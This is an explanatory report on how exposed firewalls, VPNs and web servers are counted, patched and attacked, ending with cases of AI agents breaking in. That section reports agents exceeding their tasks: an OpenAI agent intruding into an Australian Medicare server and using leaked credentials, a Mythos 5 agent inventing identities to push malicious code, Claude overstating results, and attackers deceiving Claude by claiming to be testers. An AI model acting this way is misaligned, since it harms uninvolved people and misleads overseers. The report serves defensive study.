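Owners will have disconnected some of the 20,000 firewalls that dropped out of the Cisco count, rather than patching them. CISA told agencies to take firewalls offline if Cisco no longer supported them, and other owners may have replaced old equipment at the same time. In September 2026, national agencies and IT suppliers privately advised Citrix customers to shut down their NetScaler appliances days before Citrix released a fix. If many did so, the number of exposed appliances would have dropped before a patch was available.

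The number of exposed F5 BIG-IP APM systems fell from 17,100 to 14,100 in six days, a drop of about 18%. Patching can't explain the fall, because a patched system is still exposed and stays in the count. Owners may have taken login pages offline or limited them to approved addresses. But Shadowserver had only just started this scan, and a correction to its fingerprint could also have lowered the count.

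A device also drops out of the count if its owner blocks the scanner. If Pellam's IT supplier responded to a warning about the VPN gateway by blocking Shadowserver's addresses, the count would fall by one, but the gateway would still be vulnerable.

Attacks can take a few devices out of the count. On 5 November 2025 Cisco learned of a new version of the attack that made unpatched firewalls restart. A firewall restarting when Shadowserver probed it would be missing from that day's results. Restarts are short, so this probably affected few firewalls at any one time.

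Changes to the scan can matter much more. In January 2024, Ivanti published a temporary workaround for flaws in its VPN gateways before it had a patch. Shadowserver's check looked for gateways without the workaround. Owners who installed the later patch could safely remove the workaround, but the check would then have reported their gateways as vulnerable. Shadowserver corrected the check on 2 February. Anyone comparing counts from before and after that date could mistake the correction for a burst of patching.

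Shadowserver's check for a 2023 flaw in Citrix NetScaler had a different weakness. Citrix had removed a version fingerprint from its recent releases, so Shadowserver treated any appliance that still showed one as unpatched. This check could miss an unpatched appliance if its owner had hidden the fingerprint some other way. Shadowserver reduced this risk by also flagging appliances whose files were dated before July 2023.

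A count can also stay too high. A banner-based check would keep listing Pellam's VPN gateway until somebody updated the gateway, even though its flawed login page is switched off.

Counts of both exposed and vulnerable firewalls from the same scanner would help to separate these causes. If the number of exposed firewalls holds steady while the number of vulnerable ones falls, owners are probably patching. If both fall together, disconnection or blocking is more likely. Shadowserver already collects both counts. The Cisco figures of 50,000 and 30,000 cover only vulnerable firewalls, so they don't show how many of the missing 20,000 had been patched.

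### Intruders who stay after the patch

Patching a device fixes the flaw, but it doesn't necessarily remove an attacker who has already used it. Attacks on Cisco's IOS XE software, which runs on routers and switches, show how hard it can be to count those intruders. In October 2023, attackers used new flaws in the software's web console to install what researchers call BadCandy, an implant, or small program, that let them control the device later.

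Cisco's researchers published details on 16 October, and Shadowserver ran its first full scan for the implant the next day. The attackers kept changing it:

- On 22 October they updated the implant so that the existing scan no longer worked properly. Cisco published new details a day later and Shadowserver adjusted its scan.
- On 3 November they changed it again. Shadowserver restored detection on 5 November with help from a partner.

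After each change, the number of infected devices appeared to fall until the scan was fixed, although the intruders were still there. Someone who looked only at the graph might have thought the owners had cleaned up their devices.

Shadowserver still counted about 15,000 infected devices in November 2025, more than two years after the disclosure. A count of vulnerable software versions would have missed any infected device whose owner had updated it. This count doesn't measure how often implants remained after a patch, though, because the BadCandy scan doesn't establish whether a device is patched. Many owners may never have updated, in which case attackers could reinstall an implant after someone removed it.

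In April 2026, Cisco confirmed that the group behind the 2025 attacks on its firewalls could stay on a device through an upgrade to the fixed software. The group's implant, FIRESTARTER, is in the Firepower eXtensible Operating System, the base software beneath the firewall program. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerabilities impacting Cisco ASA and FTD devices* (2025, updated May 2026) also warns that patching alone may not remove it.

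Intruders had broken into at least one US federal agency's firewall before 25 September 2025, according to Patch Day Alert's *Cisco is now telling you the patch doesn't clean the box*, and the agency later installed the patch. In March 2026, six months after the patch, CISA found that an implant on the firewall was still communicating with its operators. A banner-based scan would have classed the firewall as repaired throughout that time.

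New Zealand's NCSC warns that any firewall that ran the vulnerable software before its owner patched it could be compromised. That would include every firewall that left Shadowserver's count because of an update. Most of them probably don't have FIRESTARTER, since the group mainly targets government networks, but the drop in the count isn't evidence of whether they do.

An intruder with a stolen password can log in without an implant. In June 2026 Shadowserver sent owners a list of compromised Fortinet devices, called FortiBleed, that it had compiled with the security company SOCRadar. A second list, described in Shadowserver's *CRITICAL: FortiBleed Additional Dataset Special Report*, has fields for the stolen account name and a redacted password, and its sample entries credit the security company SpyCloud. These devices were found through stolen data, and a scan for software flaws could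 have missed them all. Updating the firewall doesn't change a password, so the intruder could still log in until the owner changed it.

### CISA's deadlines for unsupported appliances

Patching will never remove some appliances from the vulnerable count, because their makers have stopped publishing updates. The FBI and its partners, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warn in a fact sheet that state-backed attackers use unsupported firewalls, routers, load balancers and VPN gateways to enter networks and stay there.

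In February 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which orders US federal civilian agencies to get rid of unsupported edge devices. The directive's deadlines, listed below, come from Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* and Particle.news' *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace Unsupported Edge Devices*.

| Time allowed | Deadline | What agencies must do |
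|---|---|---|
| None | February 2026 | Update appliances that run unsupported software, if a supported version exists and installing it won't disrupt essential work |
| 3 months | May 2026 | List every appliance they have that is on CISA's end-of-support list |
| 12 months | February 2027 | Remove and replace appliances whose support had already ended |
| 18 months | August 2027 | Replace all the other unsupported appliances they have identified |
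| 24 months | February 2028 | Have a continuous process for finding such appliances |

The inventory may be the hardest part for an agency that has forgotten some of its equipment. The agency can check CISA's list for models that are too old, but it still has to know that it owns one. Outside scans could find appliances that face the internet and reveal their model, but would miss any that block scanners.

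The directive doesn't bind companies, cities or state governments, which probably own most of the exposed appliances. It also gives agencies until February 2027 to remove appliances that will never receive another fix. In response to the Cisco attacks, CISA gave them only 24 hours to secure firewalls for which Cisco had published a fix.

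## How often and how soon are exposed services attacked?

Attackers can find a newly exposed service within minutes, but very few of their attempts succeed. In the week after the PHP2Shell flaws became public in October 2026, GreyNoise's decoy servers received about 209,000 attack attempts, and two succeeded. Flaws that are easier to exploit can lead to break-ins much faster. Two days after a flaw in the web hosting software cPanel became public, more than 15,000 servers running cPanel were attacking other machines.

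### What happens when a search engine lists a service

Every internet address gets some unwanted traffic, because attackers sweep the internet much as scanning services do. A listing on Censys or Shodan could bring more. To find out how much, Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Cloud Watching*, set up honeypots on Stanford University's network. The honeypots imitated a website, an SSH server and a server for Telnet, an older and unencrypted way to log in remotely. By blocking the addresses that Censys and Shodan scan from, the researchers could choose what each engine saw. They compared three groups:

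- **Hidden:** eight addresses that had hosted nothing for at least four years. Neither engine could reach them.
- **Newly listed:** 18 addresses with the same empty history, in six sets of three. Each set let one engine find one service, so Shodan might see only the SSH server.
- **Formerly listed:** seven addresses that had hosted a web page for at least two years. Both engines had advertised the page, but the researchers blocked them during the experiment.

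The researchers classed traffic as malicious if the sender tried to log in, bypass a login or change something on the machine. They excluded visits from Censys and Shodan themselves. The table shows each group's hourly malicious traffic as a multiple of what the hidden addresses received.

| Service | Listed by Censys | Listed by Shodan | Formerly listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 4.0 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
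| SSH | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Telnet | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

In their text, Izhikevich and colleagues apply the figure of 7.3 to websites "listed on Censys or Shodan", but their table gives it for formerly listed addresses. The researchers had used those addresses to scan the whole internet, and the web page explained the scanning, so some attackers may have noticed them because of the scans rather than a search engine. For a currently listed website, an increase of four to six times is the better estimate.

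Even that estimate is rough, because each figure for a newly listed service comes from only three addresses. One unusual address among the three could change a ratio greatly. In the same study, one of four identical honeypots in Singapore drew visits from about a thousand times as many addresses on one provider's network as the others did. But all nine ratios are above one, so a listing probably does attract attackers.

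The attackers' behaviour also suggests that they use the engines. Traffic to listed services tended to arrive in short bursts, and attackers tried about three times as many different passwords on listed SSH servers. Scanners on three networks probed the unlisted and formerly listed websites but avoided every website currently listed on Censys, which they could hardly have done without checking its data.

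Total traffic is a poor measure of danger. Telnet servers listed by Censys received 72.6 times as much traffic as hidden ones, but only 1.6 times as much malicious traffic.

Attackers also reached the addresses hidden from the search engines, so staying off those engines doesn't keep attackers away. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says attackers discover potentially weak systems within 90 seconds and start trying to exploit them within three minutes. Those figures come from a post promoting a firewall product and may describe fast cases rather than typical ones. If they are roughly right, the earliest attackers must be running their own scans, because Censys took an average of seven and a half hours to reach a new remote desktop server in its own test.

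The Stanford honeypots had nothing behind them to break into, so the experiment measured attempted break-ins, not successful ones. A server that receives five times as many password guesses isn't necessarily five times as likely to be breached. If the password is strong and unique, the extra guesses make almost no difference.

### Do exposed organisations have more breaches?

*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), by Yang Liu, Armin Sarabi and colleagues, was an early attempt to predict breaches from outside measurements. They collected reports of more than 1,000 security incidents and measured 258 features of organisations' networks. Some features were signs of poor management, such as badly configured name servers and invalid website certificates. Others tracked how much spam, phishing and scanning came from the network. A statistical model trained on these features flagged about 90%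 of the organisations that later had an incident and 10% of those that didn't.

A false alarm rate of 10% is high when breaches are rare. If 100 of 10,000 organisations had a reported breach in a year, the model would flag 90 of them, along with 990 of the other 9,900. Only about 8% of the flagged organisations would have a reported breach, compared with about 0.1% of the rest. An insurer could use that difference to set prices, but a flag wouldn't mean that a break-in at a particular company was likely.

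The study doesn't show that exposure causes breaches either. Its features didn't include remote desktop or VPN appliances, and an invalid certificate on a website rarely lets an attacker in. Invalid certificates probably predict breaches because organisations that neglect them neglect other things too. The same neglect could leave a remote desktop server open to the internet, so exposed remote desktop might be correlated with breaches even if no attacker got in through it.

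Insurers have compared exposed and unexposed customers more directly. Coalition, an American insurer that scans its policyholders from outside, reported in its *2024 Cyber Claims Report* that those with exposed remote desktop were 2.5 times as likely to make a claim. Those with exposed Cisco ASA firewalls were nearly five times as likely, and those with exposed Fortinet appliances were twice as likely. Coalition has a commercial interest in these results because it sells security services alongside insurance. It also loses money if it misjudges which customers will claim, so it has reason to measure the risk properly, though not necessarily to publish a balanced account of it.

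Neglect alone could produce a ratio close to the one for remote desktop. In the invented example below, 5% of poorly run firms and 1% of well-run firms make a claim each year, whether or not they expose remote desktop.

| | Exposed | Not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly run firms | 600 | 900 |
| Well-run firms | 400 | 8,100 |
| Claims from poorly run firms | 30 | 45 |
| Claims from well-run firms | 4 | 81 |
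| Overall claim rate | 3.4% | 1.4% |

The exposed firms file claims about 2.4 times as often as the others only because a larger share of them are poorly run, so closing remote desktop would not prevent any claims.

The Cisco figure is harder to explain by neglect. For neglect alone to produce a fivefold difference, poorly run firms would have to file claims at least five times as often as other firms, and be at least five times as common among owners of exposed Cisco firewalls as among other firms. Several causes together could produce a difference that large. For example, larger firms may be more likely to own such a firewall, and they have more staff and systems for an attacker to target.

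An insurer could test for this by looking separately at claims for email fraud, in which a criminal tricks an employee into sending money. An exposed firewall usually plays no part in that. If firms with exposed firewalls also made five times as many email fraud claims, most of the difference would have to come from something other than the firewall. The insurer could also compare firms of the same size and industry, or follow the same firms before and after they closed an exposure.

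### cPanel: 15,000 servers in two days

A newly disclosed flaw can serve as a natural experiment because it changes the risk to thousands of servers overnight without changing how careful their owners are. One example is CVE-2026-41940, a critical flaw in cPanel, a control panel that hosting customers use to manage their websites. The flaw became public on 29 April 2026 and could let an outsider get past the cPanel login.

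According to Censys' *The cPanel Situation Is…* (2026), several groups appear to have had a working attack within 24 hours. Censys found the effects by combining its list of cPanel servers with GreyNoise's list of machines that attack others.

| Date | Hosts GreyNoise labelled malicious | Of these, running cPanel |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April | 81,053 | 106 |
| 29 April | 80,979 | 70 |
| 30 April | 87,383 | 146 |
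| 1 May | 106,514 | 15,448 |

The number of malicious cPanel servers rose about 220-fold in two days, and they made up 80% of the overall increase on 1 May. Differences in upkeep might explain which servers the attackers got into, but not why so many turned malicious at once. The sudden rise is much stronger evidence than the insurer's ratios that an exposed service can cause a breach.

Most of the labels were for guessing Telnet passwords, which is typical of Mirai, a family of malware that makes infected machines search for more victims. Censys examined a sample of malware that attackers were reportedly installing on the servers and found no attack on cPanel in it, so somebody was apparently using the cPanel flaw to get in and then installing the malware separately.

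Censys also found 8,859 hosts that showed lists of files renamed by ransomware, and 7,135 of them ran cPanel. The ransomware had probably renamed the sites' home pages, so the web servers displayed lists of files instead. The count would miss servers set up not to show such lists.

About 1.05 million hosts were running cPanel. The 15,448 malicious ones were 1.5% of that total, or 2.1% with the ransomware victims added, if no server is in both groups. Later in the same article, Censys reports only 9,595 cPanel hosts seen in malicious activity. Censys may have used a narrower search, or hosting companies may already have disconnected some machines.

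These percentages probably understate break-ins, because neither count would include a server where the intruder installed nothing easy to detect. They are also shares of all cPanel servers, including any already patched, so the share of unpatched servers that attackers broke into must have been higher. Censys does not report how many servers were unpatched.

### PHP2Shell: many attempts, few break-ins

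PHP2Shell affected far more systems than the cPanel flaw but was much harder to exploit. Up to 70% of the world's websites and web applications run on PHP, according to CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* (2026).

AI models helped find the flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Calif found one in August using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the flaws independently weeks later with the same model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Calif used only generally available models and said knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model.

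Attackers started before the fix was ready. On Amazon's security blog, CJ Moses reports an attempt against an Amazon decoy on 17 October. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes another attempt on a decoy about 16 hours before the fix. The times below are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Calif finds one of the flaws |
| 12 October | PHP's developers reserve the two CVE numbers |
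| 17 October | Somebody tries the attack on an Amazon decoy |
| 20 October | Details and sample attack code leak |
| 21 October, 10:37 | CrowdSec's software blocks its first attempt |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's developers release the fixes |
| 23–24 October | An attacker breaks into most of a group of 24 firewalls |
| 26 October | CISA adds the flaws to its list of flaws under attack |
| 28 October | An attack on a GreyNoise decoy succeeds for the first time |

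*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the start of exploitation to 17 October, when Amazon recorded an attempt on a decoy. The attempt isn't evidence that anyone broke into a real server that day, but it does suggest that somebody outside the small group preparing the fix knew about the flaw three days before the leak. That person could have heard about it from someone in the group or found it independently, as Wiz had.

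Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. CrowdSec saw 1,187 addresses send attack requests in the first five days. Half sent only one, although the known methods of attack need several requests to the same server. Only 24 addresses ever sent ten or more to a single CrowdSec sensor, so most of this activity couldn't have led to a break-in.

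The sample code that people were sharing mostly failed outside a laboratory. Modern operating systems put a program's data in unpredictable places in memory, so an attack that relies on data being in a fixed place usually fails. Greig (2026) reports in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* that the security company VulnCheck had developed a way round this protection by 23 October. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel, told Greig that some companies were using "exploitation" to mean attempts with code that doesn't work. Sophos announced a successful attack and then withdrew the claim.

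GreyNoise measured successes more directly by putting vulnerable PHP servers online and checking whether attackers managed to run commands on them. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (GreyNoise, 2026) lists 209,276 attempts between 21 and 28 October and two successes, both from the same address. That is about one success in 105,000 attempts. This rate doesn't estimate the chance that a given server will be breached, because most attackers sent code that would have failed however often they tried. An attacker with working code succeeded twice within 90 minutes, a week after disclosure.

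### The firewall break-ins

Attackers had broken into real systems several days before GreyNoise saw a successful attack. On 25 October, researchers at the security company Dream found the target lists, logs and tools of what they believe was a Chinese attacker. The attacker started with results from the search engine FOFA and narrowed them (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*).

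| Stage | Firewalls |
|---|---|
| Found through FOFA | about 19,000 |
| Left after a first selection | about 5,000 |
| In four chosen countries and running a version that suited the attack | 240 |
| Broken into | 24 |
| Pursued further | 2 |

The attacker got into 10% of the 240 targets but 0.1% of the original list. The success rate against firewalls that were online may have been well above 10%, because Censys's researchers estimated that only a fifth of FOFA's entries are live. That estimate is an average for all services, though, and the attacker may have removed dead entries while narrowing the list.

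On 22 of the firewalls, the attacker only installed a way to get back in later. The other two appeared to belong to an organisation linked to the US government. There the attacker also targeted the central list of staff accounts, and Dream recovered evidence that the attacker had extracted passwords or other credentials. PHP2Shell alone didn't give full control of a firewall, so the attacker combined it with a flaw in Linux. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers* (2026) puts the total at 25 servers, one more than Greig's count of firewalls. Dream also found AI tools on the attacker's machines, including the coding agent Claude Code, but this doesn't show how much of the attack the tools carried out.

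Most of these break-ins happened on 23 and 24 October. On the 23rd, dozens of experts were telling Greig that no attempt had succeeded, and as late as the 26th CrowdSec knew of no confirmed break-in. They had little chance of seeing these break-ins because the attacker had built a private version of the attack for one maker's firewalls. Decoys that imitate ordinary web servers wouldn't normally attract it. A lack of successful attacks on decoys is therefore good evidence against mass exploitation, but weak evidence against a targeted attack.

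*PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the compromised firewalls were made by Palo Alto Networks and that attackers hadn't compromised any WordPress site by 30 October. WordPress sites far outnumber these firewalls, so the number of exposed systems was a poor guide to where break-ins would happen. It mattered more whether someone had adapted the attack to a particular product.

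The firewalls seem to have been running outdated software, according to *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026). They are therefore not a clear example of an attacker breaking into fully updated systems. Attackers also used PHP2Shell against a European government body, where they reached password data and the secrets used for second-factor logins. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports signs that they had used an AI agent.

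### How fast owners patched PHP

On 22 October, the day after the fix, Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about 1 million on a fixed release. By that count, owners had updated only 2.4% of the services. The true share was probably higher, because a count by version can miss fixes backported to older versions.

Arghire gives 22.6 million potentially affected services on 30 October. If the two totals measured the same thing, the number would have fallen by 45% in eight days, compared with about 10% for vulnerable Cisco firewalls in the first week after disclosure. Many web servers install updates automatically, so PHP could well have been patched faster. But published PHP counts varied widely from the start, and a change in which services were counted could explain much of the fall.

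Constantin reports that the EU's cyber agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take systems offline, and Japanese banks did so without waiting for a patch. Disconnecting a server protects it even if nobody knows which versions are flawed, but it also cuts off the server's users.

People who delay patching may not get much warning when a better attack appears. Hutchins told Greig that somebody had built a scanner that could identify vulnerable PHP servers remotely. Several attackers could therefore already have lists of unpatched servers when they get working code, and could attack them at once. The cPanel attacks show that many servers can be compromised in two days if the flaw is easy to use.

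### Flaws that nobody has published yet

Suppose Pellam Tiles's website runs on PHP and Pellam installs every update on the day it comes out. In September 2026, the site would have had no published flaws, but it would already have contained the PHP2Shell flaws, which affect versions back to 5.4.0, released in 2012. After the leak on 20 October, strangers could read about a flaw in the site that Pellam couldn't yet fix, although nothing on the server had changed.

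A count of systems with known flaws would have missed Pellam's website until that week, along with every other fully updated PHP server. Such counts understate the risk from exposure because they can't include unpublished flaws. For example, AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* describes an attacker who was using undisclosed flaws in Citrix appliances and in Cisco software that controls access to company networks. An owner who had installed every available patch would still have been vulnerable.

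Counting every exposed service would greatly overstate the risk. More than 41 million PHP services were running affected versions on 22 October, but only dozens of break-ins had been reported by the end of the month. Any undetected break-ins would raise that total, but they would have to be extremely common to bring it close to 41 million.

An unpublished flaw is more likely to matter if more people can find it and turn it into a working attack. Calif and Wiz found PHP2Shell within weeks of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for 14 years. Both used a publicly available AI model, which an attacker could also have used. But an attacker would still have had to work out how to exploit the flaw, and most of the people who had the leaked details couldn't break into an ordinary PHP server a week later.

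An owner can reduce the risk from unknown flaws by exposing fewer services. If Pellam switched off the forgotten test machine and put remote desktop behind the VPN, outsiders would find it much harder to exploit a flaw discovered later in either, even before a patch existed.

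## Have AI agents broken in through exposed services?

AI agents have broken into real organisations through services exposed to the internet. In the clearest case, from June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government server on its own, without a password. Criminals and at least one state-backed group have also used AI to break in, mostly to targets that people chose. Few of these cases include a count of failed attempts, so they show that agents can get in but not how often they succeed.

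### Weak passwords on 600 firewalls

The campaign with the most confirmed entries relied on guessing passwords and exploited no flaw in the devices. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking criminal, or a small group, got into more than 600 Fortinet firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The owners had left the firewalls' administrator consoles open to the internet, protected only by a password. The attacker scanned for these consoles and tried commonly reused passwords, and a correct guess was enough to get in, as with the accountant's reused password at Pellam Tiles.

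AWS calls the targeting opportunistic, meaning that the attacker took whichever firewalls responded and accepted a password. Some of the firewalls had neighbouring addresses and probably belonged to a single large organisation or to an IT company that looks after many customers, so the number of organisations affected could be lower or higher than 600.

The attacker took each firewall's configuration file, which held recoverable VPN passwords and a description of the internal network. The attacker used these to enter several organisations' networks, copied complete databases of staff credentials and targeted backup servers. AWS regards that as possible preparation for ransomware.

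The attacker used at least two companies' AI models to write scripts, plan attacks and suggest commands. AWS describes a person running tools that AI had helped build, so the campaign is better evidence about AI-assisted attackers than about agents working alone. Guessing passwords on thousands of devices doesn't require AI, but according to AWS, AI let someone of low to medium skill produce a collection of tools that would normally suggest a well-resourced development team.

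The attacker's own notes record repeated failures because some services were patched, some ports were closed, and some flaws didn't apply to the victim's operating system. For one victim, the attacker concluded that the main targets were "well-protected". The notes list flaws in backup software, so at least some of these failures came after the attacker was inside.

AWS doesn't say how many firewalls the attacker tried. Shadowserver had counted about 50,000 unpatched Fortinet firewalls a year earlier. If the attacker tried that many, the 600 successes would be a success rate of 1.2%, but the true rate could be much higher or lower.

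### Targets chosen by people, attacked by agents

A 2025 spying campaign relied much more on an agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group's operators chose roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They gave the work to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after telling it they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

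Anthropic gives an example of how an intrusion began:

1. Claude scanned the target's systems and listed the services it found.
2. It identified a flaw that let an outsider make the server send requests to other addresses.
3. It wrote an attack for the flaw and confirmed that the attack worked.
4. A person read its findings and approved the break-in.
5. Claude carried out the attack, gained a foothold and started to explore the internal services.

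Claude's part took one to four hours, and the person's took two to ten minutes. In this example, the agent did nearly everything between receiving a target and gaining a foothold. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the intrusions followed this pattern or which products the group attacked.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work across the whole campaign. It confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means about five, the group got into about one in six of its 30 targets. It may also have broken into some of the other 25, because Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude.

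Claude also exaggerated its results. It reported obtaining passwords that turned out not to work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything, and a count of successes based on Claude's reports would have been too high.

Outsiders have had little chance to check Anthropic's account because the company published no technical traces, such as the attackers' addresses. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026), from a security company's research group, says that independent researchers disputed an Anthropic disclosure, apparently this one, because it lacked such traces.

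The same digest describes a campaign with better evidence, because researchers recovered the records from the attacker's rented servers. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person compromised nine Mexican government agencies and reached tax records, patient files and electoral systems. The attacker wrote 1,088 prompts, and the AI ran 5,317 commands. If each prompt and each command counts as one step, the AI took 83% of the steps, which is within Anthropic's range for GTG-1002. A figure of 80% or 90% doesn't mean that the AI could have finished the job alone, because the attacker still stepped in more than a thousand times.

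Researchers at OALABS, a malware analysis group, found over 1,000 agent sessions on a server that an attacker had used to run Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the attacker often gave only vague instructions. Claude then researched the exposed services, looked for possible flaws, wrote attack code and checked that it had gained access. Dividing the 14 breaches by the number of sessions wouldn't give a success rate, because an attacker can spend many sessions on one company.

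More cases came to light in autumn 2026:

- Spain's data protection agency reported the country's first personal data breach by an AI agent, as Muncaster (2026), in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, describes. This case comes from a regulator, which has no security product to sell.
- One criminal used agents to automate more than 100 attacks, compromised 27 organisations and stole over 600,000 credit card records, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records*.
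- Acronis' *BOSSAI*, by a company that sells backup and security software, describes one operator who directed 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries.

The number of victims doesn't show how an attacker got in. An agent can start from a phishing email or from access someone else has already gained. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic found an attacker who used Claude inside victims' networks but entered through VPNs that were already compromised. AI's role in the PHP2Shell firewall break-ins is also unclear.

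### Authorised tests on live systems

Companies and universities sometimes let AI agents attack their real systems. These tests are better documented than crimes, because the testers know what the agent did and the owners can confirm what it found.

XBOW, a company that sells an automated AI tester, started with the same access as anyone on the internet. It entered bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and in June 2025 it reached the top of the American ranking on HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes. The companies decided which systems could be tested. XBOW's software ranked the permitted websites by how promising they looked, and the AI searched for flaws and tested the ones it found. Staff reviewed each report before it went out, as HackerOne's rules on automated tools required.

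XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* (2025) counts nearly 1,060 reports of flaws found by its AI. By the time of writing, owners had fixed 130 of the flaws, and 303 more had passed HackerOne's first review. Another 208 reports described flaws that others had already reported. XBOW doesn't say how many websites the AI searched without finding anything, which would be more useful for judging how easily an agent can get into a given company.

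A valid bug report also doesn't mean that anyone broke into a network. Bug bounty testers stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, and many flaws wouldn't give an attacker a foothold in the network. XBOW found one of its best-known flaws in GlobalProtect, the VPN software on Palo Alto Networks firewalls. The flaw affected more than 2,000 hosts. It let an attacker run code in the browser of someone who followed a malicious link, but it didn't give the attacker control of the gateway.

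ARTEMIS, an agent system that Stanford University researchers helped to build, started with more access. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ten professionals on a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 hosts. Seven of the network's 12 sections were reachable from the public internet. The other five were accessible only through the university's VPN, which the testers could use. An outsider would first have needed a login for those five, so the overall result mixes entry from outside with attacks from inside.

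ARTEMIS submitted 11 findings, nine of which were valid, and outscored nine of the ten professionals. Several professionals found a flaw in the remote management page of a fairly modern server, but none of them found it on an older server, because current browsers refused to open that server's page, which used outdated encryption. ARTEMIS didn't depend on a browser, so it could connect and exploit the flaw.

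ARTEMIS had more trouble with graphical screens. Most of the professionals gained control of a Windows machine through a device that displayed the machine's screen in a web page, but ARTEMIS missed that route. This weakness would matter for exposed remote desktop and VNC servers. But newer models are much more capable than the ones in this test, so it may no longer apply.

### An agent that chose its own target

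On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a system that no person had told it to attack. OpenAI's researchers had asked it to study public spending on medicine, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs what followed, largely from documents released to the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

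The website was meant to be public, and anyone could request statistics from it. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, in an email that the agent had made the server "carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface". The agent had needed no account or password. It read parts of the program's files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server.

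OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information or passwords, or had kept its access. According to Coker, the Australian government has also found no sign of a wider break-in at Services Australia. These findings don't rule out a route from the server into the rest of the network, because the agent was looking for spending data and may not have tried to go further.

In this case an agent picked the organisation, found the flaw and exploited it without human help. A scanning service could have listed the site as a working web server, but it probably couldn't have identified the flaw from a banner, because Services Australia's security staff needed help from penetration testers to confirm it. An attacker with a publicly available model might not get the same result, since the OpenAI agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards.

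The number of failed attempts is less certain. The headline of *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) describes three other government systems as "potentially compromised". The health institute may be one of the three. If so, at least one of those possible break-ins failed.

OpenAI agents used simpler openings in another incident, which the company disclosed in July 2026. *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), from Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, describes two of them. A customer of the cloud company Modal had left an application open to the internet without a login, and the agent could submit code for it to run. The agent also found publicly visible account credentials and used them to enter at least four other services, where it stored and passed on data.

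Neither route required a software flaw. A scanning service could have found the open application, though it might not have identified what a stranger could do with it. It could not have detected that somebody had published the credentials for the other four services.

### Agents that went after people

Some agents on the open internet have tried to deceive people instead of attacking exposed machines. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 test runs from July 2026, in which the institute assigned agents using seven models to attack simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

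| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities, emailed the project's maintainers and used a second account to vouch for its own code. A maintainer refused the change. But the agent did briefly gain access to one outsider's system, according to the technical report quoted on the software developer Willison's weblog (2026). That person suspected the code was malicious and had run it in an isolated environment to see what it did.

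The agent had also chosen the wrong target. It searched for words related to its task and apparently concluded that an unrelated software project was connected to the simulated network. An agent that makes this kind of mistake may attack someone who has nothing to do with its goal.

We can learn little from the incident about how easily agents could have entered exposed services. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took its two actions while looking for a path into the simulated network. Breaking into an unrelated company's VPN gateway wouldn't have helped with that. But the Mythos 5 case shows that an agent may look for a way in that no count of exposed services measures.

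### How many attempts failed

Only some of these cases include both the number of successes and the number of attempts, and what counts as an attempt varies.

| Case | Successes | Attempts | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortinet firewalls | More than 600 devices | Unknown | None |
| GTG-1002 | "A handful" of organisations | About 30 organisations | Around one in six |
| Credit card thefts | 27 organisations | More than 100 attacks | Below 27%, if each attack had a different target |
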